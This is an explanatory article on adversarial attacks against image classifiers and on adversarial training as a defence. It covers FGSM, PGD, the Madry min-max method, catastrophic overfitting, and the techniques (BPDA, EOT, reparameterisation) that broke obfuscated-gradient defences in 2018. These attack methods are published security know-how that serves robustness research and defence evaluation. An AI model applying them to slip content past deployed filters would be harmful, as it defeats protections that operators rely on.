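# Adversarial Training as the Leading Empirical Defence for Image Classifiers

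## Adversarial examples and how a defence against them is judged

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration is often too faint for a person to see. In adversarial training, the developer defends the classifier by training it on adversarial examples, generating new ones against the network's current weights as training goes on. Researchers have proposed many other defences since 2013 and have broken most of them. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), a paper about attacks, still describes adversarial training as the most robust approach among those without a proof of robustness.

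The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every image they tried, and AlexNet labelled one whole set of altered pictures "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet about half still got the right label. Changes one-sixteenth that size, computed for the specific network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

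One reason to study adversarial examples is that people attack deployed systems, for instance to get an indecent image past a filter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives another that applies even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of turning up the failure, but a deliberate search for errors can find it.

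### What the attacker may know and change

A claim that a classifier is robust can be tested only if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and how far the attacker may change the input. The threat model should also say whether the attacker wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Carlini and colleagues hold critics to the threat model too. They say that an attack that exceeds the stated limit may teach something useful but does not break the defence.

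An image is, to a classifier, a list of numbers, with one for each pixel of a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for each pixel of a colour one. Nearly all the test cases come from three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Each is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The competition version of ImageNet is far larger, with about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). MNIST is by far the easiest of the three and ImageNet by far the hardest, so comparing robustness figures across them means little.

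Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single value, and the limit on it is written ε. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to eight brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change many pixels slightly or a few pixels a lot.

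*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers, set the limits that most later work uses. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 or an ℓ2 change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 on ImageNet. Robustness under one CIFAR-10 limit need not carry over to the other, because the two permit different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, whereas changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

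Croce and colleagues want limits on changes to an image to be small enough that its true label stays the same. Such limits cover only a fraction of what a real attacker could do, since even a slight rotation exceeds them. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the convention because a classifier that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, and because a precise limit lets researchers check each other's claims.

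A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and the whole defence, while a black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to submit images and see the model's answers. Secrecy gives limited protection because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled another that they had trained on entirely different data. An attacker can thus train a substitute model, create adversarial images that fool it, and use them against the target. Researchers usually judge defences against white-box attackers, following an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that survives white-box attack is also safe from attackers who know less, but surviving black-box attack does not guarantee safety from a white-box attacker.

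### How an attack finds the change

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. An attacker with access to the weights can turn this round, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss. The gradient tells the attacker, for each input value, whether a small increase would push the loss up or down and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses it once:

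x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered image, y the correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓ L, has one number for each value in the image. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1 (0 where the gradient is zero), so the attack moves each value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

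FGSM relies on the slope at one point. If the loss curves, the direction that was best at x may be poor a little way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who made it the basis of their training method, use a formula that amounts to:

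xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

The image after t steps is xᵗ, the size of each step is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted set if a step has moved it outside. For an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips any value that differs from its original by more than ε, so that it differs by exactly ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the permitted set, and further steps search along it. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the set and repeat the search from other starting points, in case one run gets stuck.

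Attacks that take several steps succeed much more often than FGSM, which takes only one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to make a classifier assign randomly chosen wrong classes to CIFAR-10 images. FGSM succeeded on 51% of the images, even with a free choice of ε, while a multi-step version succeeded on all of them.

### Why many small changes add up

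Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such faint changes can work, and their explanation can be shown with a linear classifier instead of a neural network. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and labels the image "cat" if the score is above zero. Suppose the classifier takes the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, with some of each. The attacker may change each input value by 8/255, about 0.031.

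Suppose an image of a cat has a score of 0.5. To lower the score, the attacker decreases every value that has a positive weight and increases every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or roughly 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. The score drops to about −0.46, and the answer is no longer "cat".

If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each move, and its size stays at 8/255, about half the moves raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The average shift in the score is zero, and the standard deviation is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. To flip the label of the same cat, the noise would have to shift the score by almost 29 standard deviations, which will never happen in practice.

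For n inputs with weights of size m, the worst-case shift is εmn, while the typical shift from noise grows only with the square root of n. The ratio between them is √n: about 55 for CIFAR-10, and over 500 for the 299-by-299 colour images that the ImageNet network Inception v3 takes as input. This is why a classifier can correctly classify an image with random noise added, yet misclassify it after a change of the same size per pixel that is aligned with the classifier's weights.

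The effect is just as strong on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. For a linear model of this kind, FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly.

Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that a deep network's highly non-linear function leaves between ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. The success of FGSM, which takes a single straight step, is good evidence for their view. Near-linearity cannot fully explain adversarial examples, though, since the multi-step attack would do no better than FGSM on a fully linear network.

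### What a robustness figure means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack within a named limit. The two can differ greatly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a clean accuracy of 95% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained for comparison. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack made undefended CIFAR-10 networks predict a randomly chosen wrong class every time, with an average limit of 0.013, less than half of 8/255.

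Ideally, one would measure the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general. With ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently as networks grow. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This estimate can be too high but never too low, because every adversarial example found is a certain failure, while an image that withstands one attack may still fall to a better one.

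Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 35 of those 90. Robust accuracy under that attack is 55%. If a second attack succeeds on ten more images, the figure falls to 45%, and no further attack can raise it. Every published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. An attack with a badly chosen step size or too few steps can leave that bound loose, which makes the defence look better than it is.

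An attacker has to find only one method that works, while "a defender must show no attack can succeed", as Athalye and colleagues put it. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to try hard to break it, in particular with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that specific defence with full knowledge of its details. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because those attacks were tuned against older defences.

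An empirical defence, such as adversarial training, rests on the failure of the attacks tried so far. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no change within the limit alters the prediction. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of such proofs, distinguishes exact methods, which track how much each value inside the network could change, from methods whose guarantee holds with high probability. Randomised smoothing, the main method of the second kind, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote.

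Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If 30 of the 100 images in the example above could be certified, the true figure would lie between 30% and 45%. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their leaderboard because the lower bound is often far below the true figure, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind. A certificate also covers only the images checked. As Carlini and colleagues note, it proves nothing about new images, so it is weaker than a proof of security in cryptography.

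### Defences before 2017

Attacks of this kind slightly predate the term "adversarial examples". In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors. They already set a maximum distance for the attacker's changes, and tested both an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector and one who had to train a substitute model. Earlier work had covered only linear classifiers and a few similarly simple ones.

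Szegedy and colleagues immediately tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, but their search procedure was too slow to take this far. FGSM takes little computation, which let Goodfellow and colleagues train an MNIST network on an equal blend of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples. They recomputed the examples from the current weights throughout training. The network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same size, and the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%, much as the linear calculation would suggest.

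Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) soon proposed a rival defence with better results, defensive distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The method trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. During training, it divides each network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of their attack from 95% to under 0.5%. They attributed the drop to the gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰.

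That shrinkage turned out to be the defence's only effect. In use, the distilled network doesn't divide its raw scores by the temperature, so after training at a temperature of 100 they are about a hundred times larger than an ordinary network's. The probabilities are then so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves a gradient-following attack with no direction to follow, although the adversarial examples still exist. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and fooled the network on 96.4% of MNIST images (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). A month later they had new attacks that succeeded every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues later coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defence's design makes useless to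 an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Attempts to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly did no better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017.

FGSM training had a related weakness. A network trained only on one-step attacks can learn to distort the loss around each image so that the gradient there points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. Carlini and colleagues warn that the network may then have almost perfect accuracy against FGSM but still be fooled by an attack that takes more steps or starts from a different point.

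## Madry and colleagues, 2017: training on the strongest attack available

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack in adversarial training with PGD. Their method has since become the standard form of adversarial training, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares variants that need less compute.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

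min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image, S is the set of changes that the threat model permits, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging permitted change for fixed weights. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep that damage low. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

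If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no permitted change from any attack can make the network mislabel it. FGSM training is a crude attempt at the same objective, because it treats the loss as linear when searching for the maximum.

Two groups had worked with versions of this objective in 2015, but both relied on one-step attacks. One of them reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues point out that this can't be real robustness, since an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Training minimises the loss that the attack finds, which may be lower than the worst-case loss, so the case for PGD training depends on how close PGD gets to the true maximum.

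### One training step and its cost

For CIFAR-10, one step of the training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the limit of 8/255.
3. Take seven PGD steps of size 2/255 against the current weights, clipping back to the limit after each.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower that loss.

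Mądry and colleagues train only on the altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and altered ones. For MNIST, the attack takes 40 steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.3. It uses one starting point per image, because the image gets a new one the next time it comes up in training.

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and a backward pass, to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more pair. That makes eight forward-backward passes per batch on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST, compared with one in ordinary training. The developer can't save time by computing the adversarial examples once in advance, because each weight update changes which alterations fool the network.

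### What Danskin's theorem contributes

The most damaging change to an image, δ, depends on the weights, but step 4 computes its gradient as though δ were fixed. Mądry and colleagues justify this with a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one change, δ*, maximises it, then the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. A developer who has found the worst adversarial example can therefore train on it like any other image, and a small enough update to the weights will lower the worst-case loss.

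Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Their usual components, such as units that output zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only a local maximum, so a worse change may exist elsewhere in the permitted set. They argue that the theorem still applies within the part of the set where the change PGD found is the worst, so the update at least makes progress against that example.

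A deeper problem arises when several changes to an image are equally damaging. A corollary in the 2017 paper states that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a lecture from the Swiss university EPFL, gives a counterexample with a single weight θ and a single number δ between −1 and 1. The loss is θδ. Its maximum over δ is |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, where every δ gives a loss of zero. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update makes θ negative, which raises |θ|. Madry and colleagues had proved that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and inferred that moving the opposite way lowers it, but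 at a kink, such as θ = 0 here, both directions can raise it.

The error seems to matter little in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a corrected method that combines several maximising changes, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster early in training. But PGD training still gave better results on the usual kind of network, and they say current theory can't explain why.

Theory also doesn't guarantee that the training converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that if attacker and developer alternate, each making the best reply to the other, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. Real training takes small steps rather than full best replies, so the result doesn't carry over directly. *AT-Field* (2026) argues that small steps can also go wrong, because updates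 on different batches may push the weights round in cycles. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove convergence for two-layer networks, but they assume that a linear classifier could separate the data, and they change the loss that the attack maximises. For the networks used in practice, the evidence is empirical. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

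### How well PGD solves the attacker's problem

The loss of a deep network, as a function of the image, has many peaks, and a search that climbs the nearest one might miss a far higher one. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was intractable, so they used one-step approximations. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points within the limit around each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and running it until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. They were also much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

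The runs ended at different peaks in the loss. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly perpendicular to one another. The loss dipped between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An image therefore has a great many different adversarial changes that are almost equally damaging, and PGD finds one of them from nearly any start.

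From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients, will find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

Mądry and colleagues concede that gradient searches could miss isolated, much higher peaks, and ten images is a small sample. Their conjecture also covers only attacks that use gradients.

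A high loss also does not guarantee a wrong answer, as an example adapted from Cevher shows. Suppose that the correct label is "dog", and that for one altered image the network gives probabilities of 49% for dog and 51% for cat. It mislabels the image, at a loss of −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.71. For another altered image, it gives 26% for dog and 24%, 25% and 25% for three other animals. It labels this image correctly, but the loss is higher, at −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35. An attack that maximises the loss would therefore select the second image, even though only the first fools the network.

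In a table from the same lecture, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has 46.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 45.9% under forty steps. A ten-step attack that tries each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to that of the correct class, lowers accuracy to 43.6%. So a first-order attack with a better-chosen goal can beat PGD, but in this case by only about three points.

### Larger networks

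Adversarial training can't produce a robust classifier if the network is unable to represent one, even with a perfect attack and a perfect optimiser. Suppose a straight line separates two groups of points on a sheet of paper. If each point is replaced with a small square representing all the permitted changes to it, the line may cut through some of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all may have to bend a good deal. A robust classifier can therefore need more capacity, in effect more weights, than one that only has to be accurate on unaltered images.

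Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a small network, whose two convolutional layers had two and four filters (pattern detectors), and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks did learn, and their loss on adversarial examples fell as their size grew.

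On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider. They trained each in three ways, on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. These are the accuracies on the 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean images | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
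| Standard, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. The MNIST results show that a network can be too small to train robustly at all. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that once a network is large enough to train robustly, much of the benefit of making it larger is in clean accuracy.

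### The main results

Mądry and colleagues presented a small convolutional network for MNIST and the wide network for CIFAR-10 as their best. They attacked both with FGSM, PGD, and PGD applied to Carlini and Wagner's loss function. They also tried black-box attacks, using adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
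| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD with more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD examples from a copy of the network | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

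For comparison, FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network of the same design from 99.2% to 6.4%. The robust networks lose accuracy gradually as the attack improves, and their accuracy does not collapse when the attacker takes more steps than the training attack did. They do much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, however. The attacker succeeds on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, which Mądry and colleagues describe as "still far from satisfactory".

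The first layer of the MNIST network may explain why digits were so much easier. It uses only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters only rescale the image and set every value below some threshold to zero. If a pixel is darker than the threshold by more than ε, no permitted change to it has any effect. This works well for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but photographs of animals and vehicles have no such clear gap between light and dark. The network learned these filters during adversarial training rather than having them built in. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand and left out adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

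### The public challenge

Authors who test their own defence may overlook an attack, so the team invited others to attack theirs. In the summer of 2017 they opened one contest for each dataset. For *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they released the training code and the network's design but kept its weights secret, and asked for altered versions of the 10,000 test images within ε = 0.3. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network. The best black-box entry, which used a neural network to generate adversarial examples, reduced accuracy to 92.76%.

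Madry and colleagues released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and started a white-box leaderboard in November. Their first entry, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts, reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021, almost four years later, the best outside attack had reduced it to 88.00%, less than two points lower. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 88.25%, so the restriction to first-order attacks made little difference on this network.

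The CIFAR-10 contest ran in the same way. *CIFAR10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) records that no black-box entry reduced the model's accuracy below the 63.39% achieved by the organisers' own attack. After the organisers released the weights in December 2017, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and by August 2018 Tianhang Zheng had reduced it to 44.71%. Later attacks have lowered it only slightly further. Although a contest draws only those who choose to enter, the model's robustness did not collapse as that of defensive distillation had, from near-perfect to none, under close examination.

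### Why one-step training failed

The FGSM-trained networks in the capacity experiment show how misleading a weak test can be. The wide network correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples but none of the PGD examples. It classified only 90.3% of clean images correctly, so the FGSM attack made images easier for it to classify.

The explanation is label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, which vary little, so the pattern it adds to an image can carry information about the label. A network can learn to read the label from this pattern, which raises its accuracy on FGSM examples but doesn't help against other attacks. PGD's random start and repeated steps produce more varied changes that are harder to exploit. Madry and colleagues add that FGSM is a reasonable training attack when ε is small, because the loss is then nearly linear and one step ends up close to where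 PGD would.

### Fast adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

One-step training needs two forward-backward passes per batch instead of eight, so researchers kept trying to make it work. Pan and Yao trace two early attempts. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed replaying each batch several times and reusing the gradients. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to FGSM but first added a random change to each image. This often helped, but they also identified catastrophic overfitting, a failure that researchers have worked on since. Partway through training, a network that was becoming robust suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks, though it still resists the one-step attack used in training.

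Cevher reports that one FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network peaked during training at 42.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. By the end, its accuracy under PGD had fallen to 1.5%, though it still labelled 94.2% of FGSM examples correctly. The 2017 experiment ended the same way, but this network's earlier peak shows that one-step training can produce real robustness before it fails.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained an FGSM network on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training images. Between two consecutive saves of the weights, 100 batches apart, robust accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. FGSM had been changing images in nearly the same direction as PGD, with a cosine of 0.82 (1 means identical), but the cosine fell to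 zero. From then on the training attack was useless, and the network was in effect training on clean images. The collapse is easy to miss, because accuracy under a PGD attack with only three small steps rose to 86%.

Training doesn't repair the damage because the damage barely changes the training loss. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust setting to a collapsed one and measured the loss and robustness along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while the network lost about three-quarters of its robustness. Because the loss changes so little, the gradient barely pushes the weights back.

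Other researchers have looked for the cause in what the network learns. Lin (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, points to FGSM examples that fail to mislead the network, because training on them distorts the boundary between classes and produces more such examples. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, in which a hidden pattern triggers a particular answer. This is close to label leaking, with the FGSM change as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. These explanations may be compatible, since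 they concern different aspects of the same event.

Researchers have proposed a different remedy for each explanation. Lin suppresses the abnormal examples, or perturbs the weights during training to keep the network from learning a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues repair a collapsed network by fine-tuning it or resetting some of its weights, and penalise weights that differ greatly from the rest. LIET, a method from 2025, removes label information from training.

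Pan and Yao compared more than twenty fast methods, training each three times on the same network with the same data and schedule. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test. On CIFAR-10, LIET reached 50.0% after 43 minutes of training, while plain PGD training reached 44.3% in 116 minutes. The fast methods also average the weights over time, so a fairer comparison is with PGD training that does the same, which reached 50.5% in 117 minutes. The best fast methods came within one percentage point of this result in well under half the time.

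These methods are weaker on reliability. FGSM with a random start averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, and for another method the deviation was 25 points. A method can also do well on one dataset and poorly on another. NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images, had the best result of the fast methods on CIFAR-10, at 50.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 10.2%, about half the figure for PGD training with averaging.

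Pan's remedy acts on the weights. Many training programs already keep a running average of them, which moves 0.05% of the way towards the current values after each batch. In the FGSM run, this average kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% while the current weights collapsed. Pan therefore checks robustness on a small held-out set after every epoch and replaces the weights with their average if robustness has dropped more than eight points below its best. A reset that comes slightly too late can fail. In one run, a threshold of eight points gave a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the reset came an epoch later, when the collapse had already degraded the average, and the run ended at 7.9%.

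Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four averaged 50.45%, matching PGD training with averaging while using about half the computation. Four successful runs are weak evidence, though, and Pan notes that they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because over a full run the average eventually drifts along with the weights and leaves no robust point to return to.

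## Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018: nine published defences under attack

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defences for its 2018 meeting, including Madry and colleagues' paper on PGD training. According to WIRED, three days after the conference announced its choices in January, Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, put up a web page saying that he, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had broken seven of the new defences. PGD training was not among the seven.

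### Which defences they attacked, and under what rules

Athalye and colleagues selected the nine papers that claimed robustness to a white-box attacker but offered no proof of it. The papers they left out included two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. One of the nine proposed a way to detect adversarial examples rather than a defence as such. Athalye and colleagues included it because its authors reported trying and failing to evade their own detector.

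In the first version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues examined eight defences, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and said they had circumvented all seven. The published version adds a ninth defence, by Na and colleagues, making the count seven of nine, and reclassifies one of the seven breaks as partial.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each defence on a dataset used in its original paper and under the threat model set there. If a defence used random numbers, the attacker knew their distribution but not the actual draws. The attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 gradient steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, any wrong label counted as a success. On ImageNet, they set the harder goal of producing one randomly chosen wrong class, because mistaking one breed of dog for another means little.

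In one of the nine papers, the tests match the claim less closely. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues sought a defence that would work even against an attacker who had information about it, and they argued that theirs would be difficult to circumvent. In their main white-box-like experiments, however, the attacker knew the network but was unaware of the defence. The 2018 attack therefore refutes their argument but does not contradict the results of those experiments.

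### Three ways to lose the gradient, and three ways to recover it

The older term "gradient masking" covers any defence that leaves an attacker without useful gradients. A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, as FGSM-trained networks do. Athalye and colleagues reserve "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable. They found three ways this happens and developed or adapted an attack for each.

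A defence shatters gradients when one of its operations has no useful derivative. Guo and colleagues, for instance, tried rounding each colour value to the nearest of eight levels. A value of 0.38 then becomes 0.43. Raising or lowering it by 0.001 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But lowering it by 8/255 crosses a rounding threshold, and the output drops to 0.29. An attacker can therefore still change what the classifier receives, but can't use the gradient to work out how.

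Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round this by using the real defence to compute the loss and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. Many defences clean an image with some function g and pass the result to an ordinary classifier f. The cleaned image must still look like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1. At the current image x̂ this gives:

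∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the ordinary classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses it to update the uncleaned one. If the cleaning operation doesn't resemble the identity function, the attacker substitutes another differentiable function that is close to it. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The attacker must still use the real operation on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, one of their attacks failed completely and another became many times less effective.

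Stochastic gradients arise when a defence alters the image or the network at random. The gradient then differs from one run to the next, and a step that works against one random draw may not work against another. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye had introduced with other colleagues in 2017, targets the average instead. If t is a random transformation of the image, then:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

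The attacker draws k transformations, computes the gradient under each and averages the results. The attacker draws new transformations at every step so that the attack doesn't depend on any particular set.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times in succession, feeding each output into the next run. The gradient of the whole computation is a product of the gradients of its stages. If each of 100 stages shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than 0.003% of it is left at the end, and if each enlarges it by a tenth, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Reparameterisation avoids the loop. Suppose that g is the long cleaning procedure and that the attacker can find a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves alone:

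x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

The attacker then searches over z instead of images. The cleaning leaves every candidate h(z) unchanged, so the attacker needs only the gradient of f(h(z)), which involves no loop.

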